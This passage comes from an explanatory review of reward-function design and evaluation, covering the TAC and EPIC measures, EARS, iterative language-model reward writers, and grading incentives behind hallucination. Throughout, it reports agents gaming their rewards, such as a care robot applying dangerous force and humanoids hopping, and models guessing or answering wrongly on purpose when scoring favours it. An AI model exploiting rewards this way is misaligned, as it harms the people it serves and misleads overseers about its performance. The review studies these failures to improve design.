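The mean success rate was 0.63 with TAC and 0.20 without it. The difference was significant in a one-sided Mann–Whitney test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08, and one person accounted for the entire 0.20. Reported workload was about 30% lower with TAC (p = 0.02), but people with TAC still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

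The individual weights suggest that the measure can detect sign errors. The three lowest-scoring rewards appear to contain them. Two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third rewarded it for crashing. One of the people who wrote these rewards could see a TAC of 0.42 and submitted the reward anyway. A single number can indicate that something is wrong but not which weight to change, and Muslimani and colleagues suggest extending the measure to individual terms.

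Among the higher scores, TAC predicted the trained agent's behaviour poorly. An agent trained on a reward that scored 0.68 never landed on the pad, while one trained on a reward that scored 0.62 landed there every time. This may be because TAC measures how a reward ranks trajectories, not how easily an agent can learn from it. The reward that scored 0.73 gave points only for a safe landing, so an agent would have received no guidance until it happened to land safely. TAC also counts every disagreement equally, so ranking two similar landings in the wrong order lowers the score as much as ranking a crash above a landing.

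### Differences that nobody is shown

TAC can reveal a fault only if the trajectories differ in a way that exposes it. If the person in the driving example had not ranked the risky car, the other three outcomes would have given a perfect score of 1, and the designer would not have learned that the reward accepts a crash on one trip in ten.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend showing people trajectories that differ widely, for example from agents at different stages of training. They found that scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, rising to 0.93 with 25 trajectories. This suggests that a person need not rank hundreds of trajectories, at least in a toy task. But the large set came from the same kind of partly trained agents, and the food and water were always in the same two neighbouring corners, so the comparison can't show whether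 12 trajectories would expose a fault that appears only in the harder layout. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use 500 trajectories to score automatically built rewards, which is practical because a formula ranks them.

People must also be able to see the quantity that matters. An official who ranks lockdowns from a summary of their stages and hospital overload can't object to closed stores, because the summary doesn't mention them. Video also leaves things out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it based on how the trained agent performs. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark's scores for simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36)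 and humanoid robots (0.26).

One simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video. The paper recommends giving automated judges relevant measurements as well as the images, and a person ranking the same videos would need them too.

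## Tests of methods that build a reward from stated outcomes

People often know which of two outcomes they prefer even when they can't express the preference as a set of weights. Some recent methods ask a designer to describe or compare outcomes and calculate the reward function from the answers. Others have a language model write the reward function and revise it after an agent has trained on it. Both approaches avoid some of the errors in hand-written rewards, but neither reliably prevents unwanted changes in a quantity that nobody mentions or measures.

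### From objectives to reward terms

Shi and Knox propose a procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. The designer first replaces their initial objectives with more fundamental ones, so "avoid traffic" might become "save time". They then find something measurable for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds for time or a passenger's rating for comfort. If no measurement fits, they split the objective into more concrete parts.

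The choice of measurement can create an unwanted indirect incentive. To measure collision avoidance, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes). A violent crash produces a high peak, but so does emergency braking. A penalty on peak acceleration would therefore discourage a car from braking hard for a child, and would barely penalise a slow roll into a cyclist. Shi and Knox recommend combining several measurements when an agent could exploit one of them. Adding a count of contacts with people would penalise the roll into the cyclist, but the penalty on hard braking would remain.

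The designer usually ends up with more measurements than the reward function needs, because some outcomes follow from others. To shorten the list, the designer draws a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects and never forming a loop. Each quantity has a cost, such as the effort of measuring it, and the designer marks the quantities that the reward must account for. The aim is to cover the marked quantities at the lowest total cost. By Shi and Knox's definition, a quantity is covered if

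- it is a reward term, or
- it has causes in the graph, and all its direct causes are covered.

Shi and Knox prove that a set of terms covers the marked quantities exactly when it blocks every path from a quantity with no causes to a marked quantity. A standard network-flow algorithm can therefore quickly find the set with the lowest total weight, even in a large graph.

### Coverage in the lockdown example

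In the simplest lockdown graph, the stage is the only cause of store closures, so a reward with a term for the stage accounts for closures without needing a separate term for them. This matches the earlier finding that a stage penalty protects stores.

This conclusion depends on the graph including every cause. If the town also lets the agent close individual stores by special order, but the designer leaves these orders out of the graph, closures will still look covered. The agent can then close stores by special order without any penalty. The corrected graph is:

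```
special orders --------+
                       +--> store closures --+
stage ------+----------+                     |
            |                                +--> infections --> overload
            +--> other closures -------------+

|
initial infections --------------------------+
```

Suppose the designer marks store closures and hospital overload. The stage, special orders and initial infections each have a cost of 1, hospital overload has a cost of 2, store closures have a cost of 3, and everything else has a cost of more than 3.

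| Reward terms | Are closures and overload covered? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stage, overload | No, because special orders also close stores | 3 |
| Stage, special orders, initial infections | Yes | 3 |
| Stage, special orders, overload | Yes | 4 |
| Store closures, overload | Yes | 5 |

The procedure would choose the second row, which gives a useless reward. The number of initial infections is fixed before the agent acts, so a term for it cannot influence any decision. If the other two terms are penalties, the agent will never restrict anything, even when the hospital is over capacity.

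A designer could avoid this result by giving a prohibitive cost to anything the agent cannot influence. The lowest-cost cover would then be the third row, which is a sensible reward. But the problem would return if every run started with the same number of infections and the designer dropped that number from the graph, because the stage and special orders would then cover overload by themselves. Shi and Knox's rewards are always weighted sums. Coverage ensures that the terms in the sum determine the marked quantities, but not that the sum values those quantities properly.

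Replacing an outcome with its causes can also determine how the agent achieves a goal. Suppose trip duration depends on distance, traffic and roadworks, which are easier to measure than duration. The procedure would replace duration with these causes, so the reward would again penalise traffic directly and encourage the needless detours that the first step was meant to prevent. Shi and Knox recommend using causes when the outcome is not observable during training, but a designer who can observe the outcome has good reason to name it in the reward, even if it is harder to measure.

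### Fitting the weights with questions

Shi and Knox set the weights by asking a person to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the procedure picks each question so that either answer will rule out a large share of the remaining combinations.

Suppose the weight w in the earlier lockdown reward, −overload − (w × stage), lies between 0 and 8. An official who would add one stage to avoid 4 units of overload has a w below 4. If the official would not add a stage to avoid 2 units but would to avoid 3, w is between 2 and 3. Every weight in that range led the agent in the earlier worked example to close three tenths of the stores, so these three questions would be enough. With more terms in the reward, the number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of terms.

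Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict one another, because the procedure asks only questions that the earlier answers leave open. The lack of contradictions therefore doesn't show that the weights can express what the person wants. For example, an official might want strict rules when infections are rising fast and loose rules otherwise, which no fixed weight on the stage and initial infections can express. Asking some redundant questions could reveal the mismatch, but this procedure would keep narrowing the weights and return precise but wrong ones.

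Shi and Knox report no experiments. They prove that their method for choosing terms works as stated and rely on existing results for the number of questions, but they do not test whether people can draw accurate graphs or whether agents trained on the resulting rewards behave well.

### Preferences between imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built and tested a related method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). It produces a reward function before any agent has trained, which is useful when simulations are slow or real-world trials are dangerous.

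EARS begins with a structured conversation between two copies of a language model, Gemini 3. One plays a stakeholder, and the other plays a facilitator who helps draw out objectives. They discard objectives that the available data cannot measure and write a short program to score each of the rest. For the lockdown task, these programs might measure the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the rules. The model also estimates the range of each program's total score over a run. For example, a daily score between 0 and 1 could total anywhere from 0 to 192 over a 192-day run.

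EARS then generates outcomes by picking random values within these ranges. A question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. To make the choice easier, the two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two quantities. EARS selects the pairs on which the sets of weights that fit the earlier answers disagree most. After 1,000 or 2,000 answers, it calculates the final weights.

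The main test used the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators from the earlier experiments, with two true rewards for each. A language model answered the questions after reading a description of what the stakeholder wanted. For comparison, the team also had a language model write the reward directly from the same description. The "realistic" descriptions resemble what a careful person might write, while the "detailed" ones come from a model that was given the true reward and could state its trade-offs in numbers. The table gives the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) between the new reward and the true one, averaged over three runs. A TAC of 1 means complete agreement.

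| True reward | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules too early | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, mainly health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, mainly cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
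| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did much better than direct writing on the glucose reward that prioritises health, where direct writing failed even with a detailed description. Elsewhere its advantage was usually small. With realistic descriptions, EARS did worse than direct writing on the more complex traffic reward, and when the true reward penalised early tightening, both methods ranked lockdowns in an order closer to the reverse of the correct one than to the correct one.

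The size of that penalty may explain the pandemic result. Raising the stage by one when nobody is infected incurs a penalty of 10, the same as spending 100 days at stage 4. The realistic description includes an instruction to be "very hesitant" to add restrictions when infections are low, but few readers would infer such an extreme trade-off from it. A model that gave weight to early action to protect the hospital would then give a high rank to many of the lockdowns that the true reward ranks lowest. When the description gave the trade-off in numbers, EARS improved to 0.32, while direct writing remained below zero.

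In another experiment, the answers came from the true reward, with some random noise added, instead of from a language model. EARS then scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the glucose ones. This suggests that the earlier pandemic failure had more to do with the answers than with the choice of quantities. However, the true reward can score only real steps in the simulator, so the team fitted a version of it that could score imagined totals. They fitted it to the same 500 trajectories later used to calculate TAC, which may have raised these scores.

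The short list of outcomes also improved the scores on the pandemic rewards. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the conversation and invented values for the simulator's raw variables instead, those scores fell to −0.42 and −0.05. The pandemic task has 312 raw variables, many of them irrelevant to every objective, and EARS wasted questions on the irrelevant ones.

No people answered questions in these experiments, and the team did not train agents on the finished rewards. Training matters because some rewards with fairly high TAC scores in the lunar lander study produced agents that never landed on the pad.

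Imagined outcomes also remove the causal links that create indirect incentives. EARS chooses each value independently, so a question can pair an open town with few infections even if no policy could achieve both. This helps reveal what people value, because they don't have to predict what causes what. But an official who sees only a stage and a number of critical cases may assume that a low stage means open stores, and prefer it partly for that reason. The weight on the stage would then include the value of open stores, and that weight would be wrong if the agent could later close stores without raising the stage.

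### Rewards that a language model revises

Another approach is to test and revise the reward, because the first version will probably be faulty. A language model writes several reward functions, a separate agent trains on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. Eureka, a 2023 system, made this approach popular. It ranks rewards by how well the trained agents perform the task, and gives the language model statistics on how the value of each reward term changed during training.

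Numerical results may not show how an agent completed a task. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that should walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Rewards written by people and by Eureka led it to kick or throw the package. The success rate does not distinguish throwing the package from pushing it.

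Lee and colleagues' own system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and uses a model that can interpret video to score each one. The model also reports faults such as throwing, which RDA tries to correct in the next reward. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. However, another video model judged how closely the agents followed the instructions, and it might make some of the same mistakes as the model inside RDA.

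*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the system searches for rewards. It arranges the attempts in a tree, so the language model can return to an earlier reward or combine parts of several. It still evaluates each reward mainly by the trained agent's task score, so a better search will not correct a flaw in that score.

### What helps when the conditions are equal

Comparing these systems is difficult because their designers used different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduced the BIRD benchmark to make the comparison fair. The team tested six published systems on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Most systems had five rounds of eight rewards, so each search trained 40 agents.

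REvolve, which evolves a population of rewards instead of revising only the best one, did best overall. RDA beat it only on the humanoid tasks. The other methods performed similarly, even though their search methods differ considerably.

The team then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks by adding them to existing systems. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent from the point in training when its own reward was highest
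- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

If none of the 30 had any real effect, about one would probably still look helpful by chance at the usual 95% standard. Four is more than luck would explain, but any one of them might not hold up in another test. Most of the rest had small or uncertain effects, including many that the researchers proposed themselves.

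They also built two new systems by adding a few simple choices to RDA. These ranked first and second overall, even after the team excluded the tasks they had used for development. One of them searched without access to the benchmark score, as RDA does, and clearly beat RDA.

With a fixed budget of 16 rewards per search, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether it tried all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. On the other three tasks, which were harder, trying all 16 at once gave the worst results. The researchers suspect that later rounds add little because they mostly adjust the reward's weights and leave its structure unchanged.

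### High scores for harmful behaviour

Better scores did not always mean better behaviour. The itch-scratching robot described earlier pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, yet it earned at least 75% on the benchmark's reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the task. That reward already includes terms for contact force, but a run lasts 1,000 steps, and one brief, dangerous press may barely change the total. A hard limit on force would suit this danger better than a small penalty.

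In the humanoid tasks, the problem was the reference reward itself, which allowed agents to score well without walking or crawling normally. Nine of the 67 trained agents in the researchers' sample earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether unusual training was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much as the trained agents.

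Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for how fully the agent had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for robot-arm tasks but poorly for patient care and humanoids. The correlation for a set of standard movement tasks was in between, at 0.57. The weaker correlations are uncertain, and the 95% interval for patient care runs from 0 to 0.76.

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On the patient-care tasks, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark, averaging 0.45 against 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a tool can look on video as if it is touching the patient when it is not. On the humanoid tasks, they gave lower scores, averaging 0.10 against 0.33, because the benchmark wrongly gave credit for forward movement that they did not regard as walking.

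Both raters co-wrote the paper, so they knew the purpose of the study, but they could not see which system had produced each clip. They agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less on whether the behaviour looked natural (0.54). The findings about hopping and excessive force do not depend much on their judgement, but the exact correlations might change with other raters.

The automated video judge was also about as accurate as the human raters on clips with low benchmark scores, but less accurate on high-scoring clips, where its average error was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. A system that relies on such a judge will choose between rewards less reliably as its agents improve.

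### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training an agent on every candidate reward takes time, and good behaviour in one environment can hide a fault in the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as the person wants. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the person's least preferred outcome. Comparing the two rankings directly would have revealed the error.

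Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which compares two reward functions without training an agent. It first removes differences due to potential-based shaping, since such shaping does not change which policies are best. To do this, it replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

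Here γ is the discount factor, A is a random action, and S and S′ are random situations. If shaping raises the potential of the next situation, s′, by 1, the first term rises by γ and the second falls by γ, so the change disappears. The other terms cancel changes to the potential of the current situation and remove any constant bonus.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps:

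distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Doubling every weight in a reward does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one, trained agents on each, then trained more agents in a maze with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

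| Reward | Distance, sample of random moves | Distance, sample of random and expert moves | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical scores | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from expert behaviour | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Altered to contain a false goal | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

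For the learned rewards, a short EPIC distance predicted good results in both mazes. The altered reward matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives more than the real goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the reward looked almost perfect, but an agent trained on it did as badly as any. Adding expert moves exposed the fault because the combined sample reached more of the maze. Like TAC, EPIC therefore cannot detect a fault that the sample does not include.

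### What a short distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, if the sample includes the steps a well-trained agent would take. The limit also depends on the size of the rewards, the length of the run and how well the sample covers those steps, so the distance must be very small to guarantee a small loss.

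Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) dispute how useful this guarantee is. In *STARC*, they argue that the loss should be measured across all pairs of policies, not only the best ones, and that EPIC gives no guarantee by this standard. They developed a family of distances that gives one by using information about how the environment responds to actions.

Whether two rewards are equivalent can depend on the environment. Suppose stores obey a closure order half the time. One reward gives a penalty of 1 for every order, while another gives a penalty of 2 if the stores obey and nothing if they don't. Both penalties average 1 per order, so every policy has the same average return under either reward. But EPIC compares the rewards on each outcome separately, so it can treat them as different. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that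 rewards which differ only in this way can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

This sensitivity is a flaw only if the environment stays the same. If compliance rose to 90%, the second penalty would average 1.8 and the two rewards would no longer be equivalent. EPIC is designed not to depend on the environment, so it suits a designer who expects the rules or people's behaviour to change, while the STARC distances suit one who knows the environment well and expects it to remain stable.

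EPIC may evaluate steps that could never happen, and a reward learned from data can give meaningless values for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* introduced a distance that avoids this by using an approximate model of the environment to stay close to the training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the STARC distances that correlate best with lost return take more computation because they require estimates of future return under some policy.

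None of these guarantees extends to quantities outside the reward. Consider again the lockdown reward with weight w on the stage, and suppose that overload and stage vary independently and by equal amounts in the sample. Ignoring the adjustment for shaping, the distances are:

| Weights compared | EPIC distance | Share of stores closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.9 | 0.056 | Three tenths under both |
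| 2.9 and 3.1 | 0.010 | Three tenths, then two tenths |

The second pair of rewards is much closer, yet only that pair leads to different store closures. The guarantee still holds, because an agent trained with a weight of 2.9 loses only 0.1 when judged with a weight of 3.1. The two choices score almost equally under the reward but differ more for the shopkeepers whose stores close. A designer who cares about a quantity the reward does not name has to measure it separately, even when the rewards are very close.

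The BIRD researchers used EPIC to check whether revision brings a language model's rewards closer to the reference reward. On the robot-arm tasks, the first rewards were fairly close, at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose significantly in 10. Closeness to the reference had almost no correlation with the trained agents' scores. This may be partly because the sample used for the comparison came from agents that already performed well, so it contained few of the mistakes that a learner makes. A reward can also help an agent learn without resembling the reference, as the work on useful reward errors showed.

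EPIC is hardest to apply outside benchmarks, because designers then have no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards built by different methods, arguing that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. This reasoning makes sense when the methods make unrelated mistakes. But if every designer in the town leaves out store closures, their rewards can cluster tightly and all share that omission.

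## Evidence from language models, recommender systems and human institutions

A simulator includes only the responses its programmers thought of, but people and systems in use can respond to a score in ways nobody foresaw. Researchers have measured some of these responses in language models, in a music app and among American heart surgeons. But other things often change along with the score, so the strength of the evidence in each case depends on what the researchers could hold fixed.

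### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Language models sometimes present falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In the most common kind of test, a model gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however uncertain the answer is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit.

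Right answers are the named quantity here, and false answers are unnamed because they score the same as abstentions. Answering more questions can earn more points, with extra false answers as a by-product. When developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, the benchmark has a similar effect to a reward function, although it is not one itself.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Accuracy treats errors and abstentions alike, so it ranks o4-mini first even though that model made almost three times as many errors. The comparison does not show why the models behave differently, because their rewards are not public and they differ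 in many other ways.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of two rewards, each used to train the same models. The two-value reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-value reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

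| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-value reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-value reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two-value reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-value reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

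The two-value reward made both models more accurate and almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. Compared with that reward, the three-value reward reduced Llama's wrong answers by 42.8 percentage points and its right answers by 5.7. The three-value reward is therefore better for Llama unless the benefit of a right answer is more than about 7.5 times the harm of a wrong one. For Qwen, the threshold is about 5.8 times.

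Grading is only part of the explanation, since both models gave wrong answers to more than half the questions before this training. Kalai and colleagues trace invented answers to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Later training could reduce this, but grading that rewards guessing makes that harder.

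### Corrections that stopped models answering

The obvious correction is to penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right averages

p − L × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0, guessing has a positive expected score when the probability of being correct exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

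The three-value reward has a penalty of 1, so for every question, guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *TIAR* (2026) criticises this fixed threshold and replaces the zero for abstaining with 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeeded. Abstaining then earns more on hard questions and less on easy ones. A guess earns 2p − 1 on average, which still exceeds 1 − 2p only when p is above one half. The new reward therefore doubles the difference in average reward between guessing and abstaining but leaves the threshold at 50%.

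A more serious problem can arise during training. Wei and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model gives three wrong answers, each scoring −1, and one "I don't know", scoring 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. If training subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, the abstention gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73. A designer worried about too much abstention might cut the reward for abstaining to −0.9. The average would then be −0.975 and the standard deviation 0.0433. The abstention would still get 0.075 ÷ 0.0433 = 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

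*KARL* (2026) found that groups like this one, with no right answers, dominate what a model learns about abstaining. The model can therefore learn to abstain before it learns to answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops.

Not every model collapses in this way. Wei and colleagues' Llama still answered about half the questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of −0.5, Granite never abstained and was wrong 50.8% of the time. With a reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question. Qwen-3-4B, a larger model, abstained on only 41% of questions at the same setting and was wrong on 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the training did not reduce hallucination because the models initially said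 "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

Another remedy rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) discusses a version by Damani and colleagues, which can be written as

reward = result − (stated confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right does best to state 30%, and averages 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. It has no reason to bluff about its confidence. But suppose the designer doubles the weight on the confidence term. The same answer then averages 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, scores 0. The model would gain by answering wrongly on purpose. This illustrates the paper's conclusion that correctness must have a higher weight than accurate confidence.

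Changing the training reward will not help much if developers still choose models by accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple check on four leading models of 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

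| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. The gain of 1 or 2 points at zero is less surprising, because there they had changed the check to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain.

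Without the check, the models did not follow the rule well, even though they had been given it. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Penalties on length

Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Designers therefore often penalise length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Reasoning, explanations and caveats all add to that length, so the model has an incentive to cut whichever adds least to the reward. The reward for right answers partly protects the reasoning that leads to them, but caveats have no protection unless the reward values them separately.

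*HAPO* (2025) varied the weight on length while training a small reasoning model. Before training, the model had an accuracy of 64.1% and used an average of 7,710 tokens per answer on three sets of maths problems.

| Weight on length | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0% | 5,674 |
| 0.1 | 59.0% | 3,934 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 4,085 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 3,937 |

Penalising length reduced accuracy at any weight, but a weight of 0.1 reduced it more than a weight of 1. The paper tentatively attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are right, their rewards differ only because of length, so the division cancels the weight and a small penalty has the same effect as a large one. This could explain why a weight of 0.1 shortened answers as much as a weight of 1, but not why it reduced accuracy more.

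NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the accuracy lost under length penalties to poor training methods rather than to the penalties themselves. With better methods, it cut output length by more than 70% and achieved higher accuracy than earlier models trained to produce shorter output. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tests the DLER model on four benchmarks. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose slightly on the two easier benchmarks, from 89.8% to 91.4% and from 92.1% to 93.2%, but fell on the two harder ones, from 52.4% to 49.5% and from 39.4% to 35.6%. Better training therefore seems to remove much of the loss, but hard problems may still need the extra reasoning.

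*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length and found that accuracy in maths and coding peaked at an intermediate length. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty wrote increasingly long final answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length, apparently because the reward indirectly favoured long answers. Adding a penalty corrected this incentive, keeping the answers shorter and letting the reasoning grow.

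Accuracy is also what the reward protects, so measuring it is a poor way to detect side effects. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) tested models whose developers had shortened their reasoning by various methods. The shortened models were often less safe, more prone to hallucination or weaker across languages, and ordinary reasoning benchmarks did not reveal the decline. A training method designed to preserve these qualities reduced them much less, but it shortened the reasoning by only 19.3%.

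The evidence on caveats is less direct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that models tend to write more when they are uncertain, because they hedge and qualify, and that reward models, which predict the answers people prefer, tend to score confident answers higher. A penalty on length could therefore remove honest hedging and leave a shorter, more confident answer that is no more likely to be right. The paper argues more broadly that correcting one bias in a reward tends to shift the pressure to another.

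### Recommendations on Spotify

The theoretical recommender discussed earlier recommended less diverse content when its reward covered only revenue and engagement. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomised experiment on a real recommender, in which Spotify recommended podcasts to two groups of users to increase listening. One group saw podcasts that were popular among people of similar age and background, while the other saw podcasts chosen based on their own music history.

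Spotify's personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9% and reduced the diversity of each user's listening by 11.5%. Diversity across the whole group rose by 6.0%, because users became less like one another. The narrower listening looks like a by-product, because Spotify would still gain by personalising the recommendations if each user's tastes were going to narrow anyway.

Because assignment was random, these changes can be attributed to the personalisation. The comparison of OpenAI's two models doesn't support a causal conclusion this strong. But both groups' recommendations had the same objective, so the experiment compares a stronger and a weaker way of pursuing engagement and can't show what a different objective would have done. It is also unclear whether the change was bad for listeners, who may simply have found more of what they like. The paper warns that narrower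 listening could affect how long users stay with the service, and it recommends optimising for engagement and diversity together, which the experiment did not test.

Platforms that try to correct a recommender from outside can also change the data it learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a content moderation campaign that a platform ran for the public good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from their new behaviour and rearranged their feeds. The platform became more engaging, even after the campaign had ended. An evaluation of the campaign's immediate results would have missed this, because the recommender was still optimising the same quantity with new data.

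### Published death rates for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon rates that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only for what their databases recorded. A surgeon who could see that a patient's diabetes was unusually severe could protect the published rate by declining to operate, and any harm to the patient would be a side effect.

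Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in 1987–1994 records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the two states after publication with the change elsewhere over the same period.

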